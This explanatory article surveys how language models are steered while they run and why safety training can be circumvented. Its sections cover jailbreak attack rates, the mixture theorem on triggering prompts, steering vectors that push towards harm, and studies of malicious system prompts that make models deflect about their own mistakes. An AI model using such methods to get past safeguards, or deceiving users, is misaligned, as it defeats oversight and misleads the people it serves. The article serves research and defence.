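# Steering language models away from their safety training, and whether to restrict the methods

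## How language models are steered and what safety training does

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with such a model. Engineers call running a trained model inference, and *inference-time control* is any method of changing a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. Anyone who runs a model can do this by giving it different text to work from or, with enough access, by altering its calculations. Companies rely on these methods to keep their models accurate and safe, but people with other aims can use them too.

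### From text to the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token and adds it to the text, and then the computation runs again. A reply of a few hundred words takes at least a few hundred runs. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over a dozen words after "My favourite colour is".

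Most current models share a design, the transformer, in which each token enters as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two working parts. Attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" a few words earlier. A small neural network, the multi-layer perceptron, then works on each position separately and often supplies factual knowledge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on models' internal workings, set out how the parts combine. Leaving aside some rescaling, it is plain addition:

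*state after a layer = state before it + attention output + perceptron output*

The model's internal state is therefore a running total that every layer adds to, and the total after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. Someone with access to the running total can add to it too.

### What safety training changes

A language model first learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues text of any kind. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) points out that the training text contains enough bad behaviour for the model to pick it up.

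Developers then train the base model further by showing it sample answers, rewarding outputs that human raters prefer and penalising those they dislike. *Safety training* is the part of this work that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably. A *refusal* is a response in which the model declines a request. The developer decides what counts as harmful. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to follow users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as it safely can.

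This training changes the probabilities of the model's words, so that it will very likely begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. But the rewards depend on what the model writes, and nothing in the training checks what information it retains. Developers also would not want to remove all the information a harmful answer could use, because the chemistry behind a poison is also needed to treat poisoning.

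Barez and colleagues cite two 2024 papers by Jain and co-workers for the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them. Later training on unrelated tasks can accidentally bring the suppressed behaviour back, which would be hard to explain if the ability were gone. Wolf and colleagues reached a related conclusion mathematically. In their simplified model, if training makes a behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt can still trigger it.

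Removing an ability takes a different approach that starts earlier. O'Brien and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining text so that the model never learned it. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models remained resistant after 10,000 steps of deliberately harmful retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. This is good evidence that being unwilling and being unable are different conditions in a model. Filtering is expensive, though, because it has to happen before pretraining, and a model with a search tool may still look up what it never learned.

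### Controls while the model runs

The most accessible way to steer a language model is through the text it is given. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages, usually by the developer or by the company deploying the model. A recipe website might use one to tell its assistant to give all quantities in metric units. An *in-context example* is a sample exchange placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. If the prompt includes two product descriptions in a shop's house style, the model will usually write a third in the same style.

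*Prompt-based steering* is inference-time control through text of either kind. Barez and colleagues use the phrase for safety measures, such as system prompts that state safety requirements and examples that elicit safer responses, but the same mechanism can serve other purposes. They rate it highly as a practical tool because it is among the simplest ways to control behaviour and often works better than methods that act on the model's internals. For that comparison they cite AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. Prompt-based steering also improves as models get better at following instructions and at giving safety instructions due priority.

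They name two weaknesses of prompting. Instruction-following can decline over long conversations, where the accumulated history tends to keep the model in its earlier patterns of behaviour and makes it worse at detecting and refusing unsafe requests. A prompt also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an attack that removes or circumvents the prompt exposes any behaviour it was suppressing. One might add that prompting's main strength is also a risk, because a model that follows instructions well does so for anyone able to write them.

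In *activation steering*, the operator changes the model's internal state by adding a vector, at a chosen strength, to the running total while the model computes. This shifts the outputs towards the behaviour that the vector represents. Barez and colleagues give an invented example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A patient reports having fainted, and a medical assistant recommends going to hospital. The patient objects that it is probably just stress, and the assistant gives way. Adding a vector that represents holding to an honest assessment makes the assistant less likely to give way. The method needs no retraining, but vectors derived from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks. The reviewers recommend steering as a complement to other measures.

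The remaining way to steer a model is to change how the next token is chosen. The model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, and software picks one using adjustable rules. Always picking the most probable token makes the output predictable, which suits copying an invoice number into a form. More randomness suits suggesting twenty names for a café. The software can also exclude tokens, so that a program expecting "yes" or "no" never receives a paragraph.

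### Who can reach which control

Access to these controls depends on how the developer releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, arranges the options on a scale. At one end are models that outsiders cannot use at all. Then come models that people reach through an app, models that other companies' software can call through a programming interface (API), and models that customers may also retrain through such an interface. Further along are *open-weight models*, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. For inference-time control the differences come down roughly to this:

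| Who | Text | Choice of next token | Internal state | Filters around the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chatbot | Own messages | No | No | No |
| Deployer building on a hosted model | System prompt and in-context examples | Often some settings | No | Can add filters, cannot remove the developer's |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Holder of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can leave them out |

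Several parties can give instructions to a hosted model, and those instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which each instruction has a level of authority. The model should give priority to the higher level, and hard safety boundaries take priority over any user request. The model follows this ranking only as far as its training has taught it to, because the system prompt and the user's message reach it as tokens in one sequence, with no access control separating them.

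No one can enforce the chain of command on an open-weight model. The person running the model writes the system prompt, can edit the internal state, and can retrain the weights to undo the safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that release is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a file down, which deters casual misusers, but copies survive elsewhere, and a developer who later finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the fixed version. The Report also describes considerable benefits. Groups that could never afford to train a model can adapt an open-weight one to a minority language, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and look for faults that the developer missed. Much research on internal states also depends on access to open-weight models.

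### Safeguards inside and around the model

People usually use a language model as part of a larger system. In the Report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. Safety training changes a model's weights, so any copy of those weights includes its effects. Other safeguards are part of the system. The most important is the *safety classifier*, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If the model writes a dangerous answer despite its safety training, a classifier on the output can still block it before the user sees it.

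Barez and colleagues note that simple classifiers need little computing power but break easily, while more capable ones need more and slow the reply. Filtering with a classifier doesn't make the model itself safer, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the classifier.

Developers therefore combine safeguards. If safety training and a classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent, the pair would miss one in a hundred. But an attacker who knows about both can look for an input that defeats both, and then the failures are no longer independent.

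### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Many jailbreaks work for only one request or one kind of request. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of harmful requests, so it is far more useful to an attacker, who can keep reusing it. Developers search for both through *red-teaming*, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses.

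The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. The rate depends on how many attempts each request gets and on who or what decides whether an answer is harmful. Tests produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers mostly use an automated judge. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines a judge as a language model with a prompt that tells it how to judge. The judge returns a verdict and an explanation, and researchers check the verdicts against examples whose correct label they already know.

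Judges have done well on such checks, but the checks mostly use ordinary responses, and attacks produce unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used judges against 6,642 human labels, on responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, one judge scored 45% on one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Adding more judges helped little, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

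False alarms especially distort results when an attack makes many attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any one of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred independent harmless responses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The test then records a successful attack even though every response was harmless. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after correction.

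The near-chance accuracy, however, was measured only on responses that another judge had already flagged. The researchers limited human labelling to these because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. The sample therefore leaves out most of the easy cases and cannot be used to estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The result is strong evidence that judges overcount successes in contested cases, but it does not show that they are wrong about half of all responses.

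Even if a judge scored every response correctly, a successful attack might not be dangerous. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work, so a confident but useless answer could count as harmful. An attack success rate also does not measure *capability gain*, which is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

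### The question

Inference-time controls are *dual use*, meaning that people can use them to protect or to harm. A deployer who learns which instructions make a model more careful also learns something about which would make it less careful, and a researcher who publishes a way to strengthen refusal may also be publishing a way to weaken it. Secrecy has a drawback too, because other developers cannot fix a weakness they have never heard of. Computer security partly addresses this problem through *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed delay, but nobody can recall an open-weight model for repair. It remains an open question who should be able to use a control that works in both directions, and how much those who understand it should publish.

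## Theory: why a control can work in both directions

Three mathematical accounts explain why a method that makes a language model safer can also make it less safe. Each describes something much simpler than a real model, so its conclusions may not apply to a real model that violates its assumptions.

### Rare behaviours and long prompts

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues, that some prompt can trigger any behaviour which training has made rare but not removed, treats the model as a mixture. Pretraining text comes from many sources, some courteous and some abusive. One can therefore regard the model as a blend of an ill-behaved component, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved component with the remaining weight:

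*P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊*

Here P is the probability that the whole model assigns to a stretch of text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities its two components assign to it. Safety training reduces α.

A prompt changes the weights again. Someone who opens a book in the middle and finds three insults on the page will expect a fourth, and the mixture responds to its prompt in much the same way:

*odds of the ill-behaved component = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)*

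This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, and it works equally well in either direction. Text more typical of the ill-behaved component raises the odds of more bad behaviour. A safety-minded system prompt lowers those odds because it is more typical of the well-behaved component.

The theorem needs some further assumptions. Every sentence must have a true score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The ill-behaved component must keep scoring below some negative level whatever prompt it receives. And the two components must stay different enough that each further sentence of ill-behaved text multiplies the odds by at least e^β on average, where β measures the difference. Under these conditions there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score to within a small margin ε of that negative level, and the prompt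 needs no more sentences than

*(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β*

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making a behaviour much rarer adds little to the length. If α is one in a million, β is 2 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives just under nine sentences. If further training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the length rises to just over twelve.

Wolf and colleagues also calculated how much some common defences lengthen the triggering prompt, though none of them rules it out. With a fixed protective prompt in front, the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text to outweigh them. Generating n replies and keeping the best-scoring one adds only (log n)/β sentences.

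Wolf and colleagues tested the predictions on Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained open-weight model from Meta, using traits such as agreeableness. Nobody knows how to extract a real ill-behaved component from a model, so they substituted a copy retrained to show the undesired side of the trait. The model's behaviour worsened with prompt length roughly as predicted, and a standard protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in its base model. Safety training may therefore make bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out, though they leave this as a conjecture.

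Some independent evidence supports the idea that safety training mainly shrinks α. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar formula to how models pick up a behaviour from in-context examples. Compared with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the version trained to follow instructions had a lower starting probability of unsafe behaviours but could still pick them up from examples. In small models trained on artificial data, however, heavier retraining also changed what the models knew about the disfavoured patterns. Formulas with no Bayesian content fitted about as well, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

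The requirement that α be above zero is easy to meet, since a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. The more demanding assumption is that the mixture contains a coherent component that behaves badly after any prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. If developers had kept the relevant material out of pretraining, the model might have no such component.

### Prompts as evidence, steering as a change of prior

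The theorem covers only text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, bring activation steering into the same framework. They work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 50% chance is a log-odds of zero, and less likely events have negative values. With the exponent written as k, their equation is

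*log-odds of a trait = b + a·m + γ·Nᵏ*

The constant b is the model's tendency towards the trait before any examples or steering. N is the number of in-context examples that display the trait, and γ sets how much they count as evidence. Because k is less than 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The steering strength is m, and a converts it into log-odds.

The steering term rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its internal state. If the log-odds of the trait depend linearly on how far the state lies along that direction, then adding a vector along it shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change to the prior, the probability assigned before any evidence is considered. Examples in the prompt supply the evidence, and their effect on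 the log-odds adds to the effect of steering.

For a harmless example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering in rhyme, which is a log-odds of about −4.6. The table gives the result of shifting the log-odds in steps of 3.

| Shift | Log-odds | Chance of a rhyming answer |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −7.6 | 0.05% |
| None | −4.6 | 1% |
| +3 | −1.6 | 17% |
| +6 | +1.4 | 80% |
| +9 | +4.4 | 99% |

Since m can be positive or negative, anyone who can add 3 to suppress a bad habit can also subtract 3 to encourage it, using the same vector and the same access. The chance can also change abruptly. Each row adds the same amount to the log-odds, but going from −3 to no shift raises the chance by less than one percentage point, while going from +3 to +6 raises it by 63 points. A tester who tried only small shifts could easily conclude that the control has little effect.

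Since the terms add, text can offset steering. Suppose, with invented values, that N examples add the square root of N to the log-odds. The model then becomes more likely than not to rhyme after about 21 examples. Protective steering of −3 raises that number to about 58, and steering of +3 lowers it to three. In this equation, enough examples always overcome the protective steering.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five traits: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a particular statement. They varied the number of examples from zero to 128, steered the model towards and away from each trait, and fitted the equation's constants to part of the results. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 for Llama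 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation was also 0.98 for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, which took on the traits after far fewer examples.

The equation also predicts how many examples it takes to make a trait more likely than not, the point where behaviour shifts most suddenly. The predicted numbers correlated with the measured ones at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 for Qwen. Someone who has measured a model at a few settings could therefore estimate how close it is to a sudden change.

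This is strong evidence that the equation has the right form for these tests, but the tests were favourable. The researchers chose traits that models rarely show by default and learn quickly from examples. For traits that models already show readily, such as an interest in science, the correlation was 0.87 rather than 0.98. The researchers also fitted averages over many prompts, which hide the variation between individual conversations. The held-out results came from the same traits and models as the fitted ones, so the correlation of 0.98 does not mean anyone could predict a new trait without measuring it first.

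The equation also fails outside a limited range. At high steering strengths the answers drifted towards 50%, which is chance on a yes-or-no question, and in one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the log-odds in two of the same models rise linearly only at low strengths, then level off. They hypothesize that training keeps a model's internal states within a familiar region, and that the later layers can't reliably process states outside it. Their equations allow a different response on each side of zero, so reversing the sign need not produce an equal and opposite effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites earlier work on "anti-steerable" concepts, for which the vector has the reverse of its intended effect.

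### What steering costs

If steering were free, a developer could set it very high and leave it there. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derive a limit on how far this can go. They score each answer +1 if it is aligned with the desired behaviour and −1 if it is not, and call the average score A, with A₀ as its value before steering. For steering of strength r towards the desired behaviour, they prove that

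*A ≥ tanh(s·r + arctanh A₀)*

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to +1, and s depends on the model and on how well the vector separates good answers from bad. Put into log-odds, this says that the log-odds of an aligned answer rise by at least 2s for each unit of strength. That is the same straight line as in the belief-updating equation, derived from different assumptions. Here the main assumption is that aligned and misaligned answers occupy separable regions of the model's final internal state, and that the steering pushes from one towards the other.

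Helpfulness in this framework is the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the behaviour. Relative to such a question, the steering vector is assumed to point in a random direction, so it favours some wrong answers and disfavours others. These effects do not cancel. Probabilities depend exponentially on the internal state, so the wrong answers that gain will gain more than the others lose. If P₀ is the chance of a correct answer before steering, the result is

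*chance of a correct answer ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)·c·(1 + d·r²)]*

where c and d are positive constants. The loss grows with the square of the strength at first, while the log-odds of alignment grow in proportion to it. Suppose a strength of 1 moves the log-odds by 3 and costs one percentage point of accuracy. A strength of 2 then moves them by 6 and costs about four points. In the rhyming example, that would be enough to go from 1% to 80%. Gentle steering is therefore good value, and strong steering is not.

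Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the safety-trained version towards harmful and racist ones. Alignment followed the S-shaped curve in both directions. Performance on knowledge questions and programming tasks was best near zero steering and declined as the strength increased. Steering a model towards harm therefore also makes it somewhat worse at answering questions, as steering it towards safety does.

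The theory fits the results better in shape than in size. When the researchers fitted the alignment curve to the results, they got values of s between 0.5 and 3, but their direct measurements of the model's internal state gave only 0.1 to 0.4. The bound on helpfulness also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely next tokens. The paper treats about ten as typical, which makes the probability about 80%.

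Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) support the quadratic loss of performance with a separate derivation in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They start from a model that has learned its training data perfectly. Its error is already as low as possible, so a small push in either direction can only raise it, and near a minimum the rise is quadratic. In their tests on eleven language models, the quadratic rule held only at strengths close to zero. At high strengths, the error levelled off because the output no longer depended on the prompt.

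That finding weakens the trade-offs paper's claim that strong enough steering can guarantee an aligned response to any adversarial prompt. Within the framework, the guarantee follows from the first inequality, but a model that ignores the question is useless as an assistant. Using the guarantee also requires control of the model's internal state, which anyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model has.

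The loss of general ability from steering also varies with the method. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes one that kept over 95% of the effect of a standard version while holding this loss below 10%. Xu and colleagues also report a method that preserves more ability, although they note that their experiments leave safety-critical content largely unexplored. Better methods of this kind make protective steering more practical, but they would also reduce the loss of ability from harmful steering.

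### What theory cannot show

The mixture theorem proves that such a prompt exists, but safety training can still be useful if the prompt is hard to find, just as a combination lock is useful even though some combination opens it. The theorem builds its prompt from the ill-behaved component, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge a real attacker cannot reach directly. They got around this in their experiment with a retrained stand-in, but making one required access to the model's weights. For a hosted model, the theorem doesn't estimate how many attempts or how much skill an attacker would need, or how likely the developer would be to notice.

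The theories also do not predict how competent the harmful output would be. The mixture theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will score badly, and a rude or boastful sentence can do that. The belief-updating experiments measured yes-or-no answers about personality, and answering "yes" to a statement typical of a psychopath does not show that a model can plan a crime. The trade-offs paper measures competence, but on ordinary exam questions and programming tasks, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well a steered model would carry out a dangerous task.

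All three accounts describe a model on its own, so none of the equations above includes a safety classifier. The closest result is the one on choosing the best of n replies, but that procedure always returns a reply, and a classifier can block them all.

Theory does set one limit on classifiers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A powerful model can do enough computation to uncover a harmful request hidden this way, but a filter that uses much less computation can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They also prove a related result for output filters, in settings where judging harm is itself hard.

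These proofs rely on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions to show that no outside filter can protect every possible model. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Experiments are needed to measure how much protection a particular classifier adds to a particular model, and the results may change whenever developers update either one.

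## Controlled experiments with prompts

In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that safety-trained models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included examples of compliance with other harmful requests. They also tested whether examples of refusal would protect models against jailbreaks.

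### Safe examples as a defence

To use *in-context defence*, the developer places one or two sample exchanges before the user's message, each containing a harmful request and a refusal. The examples need not resemble what the user asks, and the developer can reuse them in every conversation.

Wei and colleagues tested the defence on GPT-4 and on three open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard set of about 500. They scored the responses with a list of refusal phrases and a judge model, and a person decided when the two disagreed. The table gives attack success rates for two existing attacks that need no access to the target model's internals.

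| Model | Attack A, no defence | Attack A, two safe examples | Attack B, no defence | Attack B, two safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% | 4% | 59% | 48% |
| Llama 2 | 21% | 0% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen | 35% | 21% | 43% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 0% | 20% | 2% |

Two safe examples did at least as well in every case as a written reminder to be safe. They did less well against attackers who could see inside the model and design their input around the defence. One such attack's average success rate on the three open-weight models fell only from 65% to 40%. The defence also weakened when the user's message contained harmful examples. Against a single harmful example, two safe ones cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 8% to 1%, but when the harmful examples greatly outnumbered the safe ones, the rate fell only from 87% to 56%.

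Performance on a set of ordinary language tasks barely changed. GPT-4's average score went from 88.1 to 89.4 and Vicuna's from 70.3 to 69.8. Replies took at most 2% longer. However, a model primed with refusals seems most likely to wrongly refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, and these tasks do not focus on such requests.

Wei and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why so few safe examples are enough. In their mixture model, which is like that of Wolf and colleagues, safety training has already given the well-behaved component most of the weight. But the theorem covers only harmful requests made without a jailbreak, which a safety-trained model would usually refuse anyway.

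### Later tests of the defence

The original defence did much worse in a later test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, inserted ten safe examples into the prompt and ran four attacks that work through the preceding conversation, each on two sets of harmful requests. They also tried a variant with a single safe example placed after the user's request, immediately before the model's reply. These are the average success rates over the eight combinations:

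| Model | No defence | Ten safe examples | One safe example, placed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 66.5% | under 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.2% | 38.6% | under 3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 45.7% | under 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 38.7% | under 3% |

Both the attacks and the models differ from those of 2023, so the table does not prove that newer models respond less to safe examples. The position of a safe example clearly matters, though. In one test on Llama 3.1, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence. With a single safe example added, it succeeded 58% of the time when the example was at the start of the context, 42.5% when it was in the middle, and 4.2% when it was at the end. This helps developers of hosted models, who assemble the final text and can add a safe example after the user's text.

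The final example only slightly worsened the models' performance in ordinary use. Llama's average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and it wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless requests on one test, up from 9.0%. On another test, Qwen's rate of wrong refusals doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

The results against attacks need more caution. Two of the four attacks had a success rate of exactly zero on every model and both request sets, according to an automated judge. All four attacks also predate the defence, so the low rates are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows that a safe example will follow. Wei and colleagues' defence lost much of its effect when they let attackers prepare for it.

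Safe examples can also interfere with a system prompt. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two protective system prompts, mostly on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The role prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and the task prompt told it that its task was to answer safely. Each helped a great deal by itself. Under six kinds of attack, the share of safe responses from Qwen3 8B rose from 75.6% to 98.8% with the role prompt and to 93.1% with the task prompt.

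Adding three examples of refusal had mixed effects. In Qwen 7B, an older model, the examples raised the share of safe responses by 4.5 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by 13.6 points with the task prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples reinforce a role but distract from a task.

Their wider results support only half of this. On average across four test sets, examples of refusal lowered safety by 4 points with the task prompt, but they also lowered it by 0.9 points with the role prompt. When Qwen3 8B ran in its reasoning mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering, the examples lowered safety on AdvBench by 13.2 points with the role prompt and 15.9 with the task prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that two protective texts will protect better than one, and has to test the combination on the model that will use it.

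### Opposed system prompts

A model that refuses harmful requests can still lie to users or treat them coldly when answering legitimate questions. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues studied these failures in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) by giving the same model opposing system prompts. The malicious prompt was a controlled stand-in for misalignment, because the researchers could switch it on and off and measure how much of the damage a correction repaired.

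The honesty test had 112 scenarios. In each, the system prompt gave the model a job and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw while reviewing code. The affected user then asked about the work. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in the closing instruction, which was either to report truthfully or to deflect. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonesty. The compassion test used 40 messages from people in emotional difficulty, with system prompts that called for either a compassionate or a dismissive reply.

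The correction was activation steering, with vectors derived from the model's own responses under the opposed prompts. The simplest version pushed the internal state by the same amount at every token. Two selective versions first checked which side of a boundary the state was on, and changed it only if it was on the dishonest or dismissive side. One of these moved the state to a fixed target. The other mirrored it across the boundary, so that states further on the wrong side moved further. An automated judge scored the replies from 0 to 100:

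| Model and trait | Good prompt | Malicious prompt | Malicious, uniform push | Malicious, fixed target | Malicious, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

The system prompts alone changed Llama's honesty score by 69 points. Its replies under the malicious prompt scored 94 for coherence, against 95 before, so a user would have had no obvious sign of a problem. Steering recovered between 81% and 95% of the lost compassion across the two models, but only 37% to 78% of the lost honesty.

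The correction also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from its normal 82.2%. The fixed-target version set for honesty restored the most honesty in Llama but lowered the score to 65.8%. The mirrored version restored less honesty and lowered the score only to 78.9%. The fixed-target version lowered the score so much because the internal states for many neutral exam questions lay on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method changed them too.

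Steering worked best when the researchers also applied it while the model processed the prompt. When they steered only while Llama wrote its reply, honesty reached 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 when they steered throughout. They suggest that steering during the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins.

Obeying a malicious instruction may not closely resemble misalignment that arises in training, so Herbster and colleagues also tried the honesty vector on a copy of Llama retrained on risky financial advice. The retraining had lowered the model's score on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, from 56.3% to 46.2%. The selective methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original score. On a broader set of questions, retraining had raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% and 20.8%. The results from the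 prompt experiments therefore carried over well for honesty, but steering left about half of the wider misbehaviour in place.

The researchers chose the steering strength and location that scored best, which tends to inflate the results in the table. The MASK results are reassuring because they come from testing the same configurations on new questions. Similarity between the steered and honest replies, measured without the judge, also peaked at about the same locations in the model.

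### Trained values and prompted values

A model can express concern for safety because training gave it that tendency or because a prompt tells it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the same internal mechanism is responsible in both cases. They used ten values, including benevolence, security and power, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

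They used 26,334 messages that real users had sent to language models, and collected replies to them both with no system prompt and with a prompt naming a value to prioritise. In each condition, they split the replies into those that expressed the value and those that did not, and subtracted one group's average internal state from the other's. For each value, this gave a "trained" vector from the replies without a system prompt and a "prompted" vector from the replies with one.

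The two vectors pointed in partly similar directions. Adding either one to Qwen 2.5 7B made the model express the value more strongly. On a questionnaire with a six-point scale, the average increase over five languages was 1.74 points for the trained vectors and 2.21 for the prompted ones. The researchers then removed from each vector the component in the direction of the other. The remainder of the trained vectors added only 0.47 points, while the remainder of the prompted vectors added 1.62. Prompting therefore seems to use much of the mechanism learned in training and to add something of its own. When the model answered in free text, however, the two remainders had almost the same effect, 0.48 and 0.52 on a ten-point scale, so the larger effect of the prompted remainder may depend on the questionnaire format.

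The additional part was similar across all ten values, which suggests it has little to do with any particular value. Han and colleagues link it to following instructions in general. Strengthening it helped the model obey instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but did little for formatting tasks that seemed beyond the model's ability. Strengthening it also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

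Protective and malicious system prompts may both rely on this general obedience. That would fit the large swing in honesty that Herbster and colleagues measured, though they did not test this. But Han and colleagues studied broad human values in open-weight models, and refusal might work differently.

Chen and colleagues recorded the internal state of two open-weight models as the models processed the same harmful request after an increasing number of harmful examples. As the number grew, the state moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. This suggests that a model may stop refusing because it no longer represents the request as harmful.

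### Protective prompts and the limits of refusal tests

*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) tests whether a system prompt can protect users from a model that is already behaving badly. The researchers used activation steering to make three open-weight models respond poorly to people in distress, for example by playing down the distress or encouraging them to avoid their problems.

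The researchers then looked for wording patterns in the harmful replies and had GPT-4o write ten candidate system prompts to counter them. Over ten rounds, they kept the prompts that scored best, then combined and varied them. The final test used 60 conversations of 20 turns each with an altered version of Llama 3.1 8B. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

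| System prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.43 |
| Generic safety prompt 1 | 2.62 |
| Generic safety prompt 2 | 2.66 |
| Generic safety prompt 3 | 2.38 |
| Prompt developed from the harmful replies | 2.88 |

The specially developed prompt helped most, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap to an unaltered Llama, which scored about 4.1 on a larger set of similar conversations. One of the generic prompts did not help at all. The researchers reported this comparison for only one small model, so it gives little idea of how well such prompts would work elsewhere.

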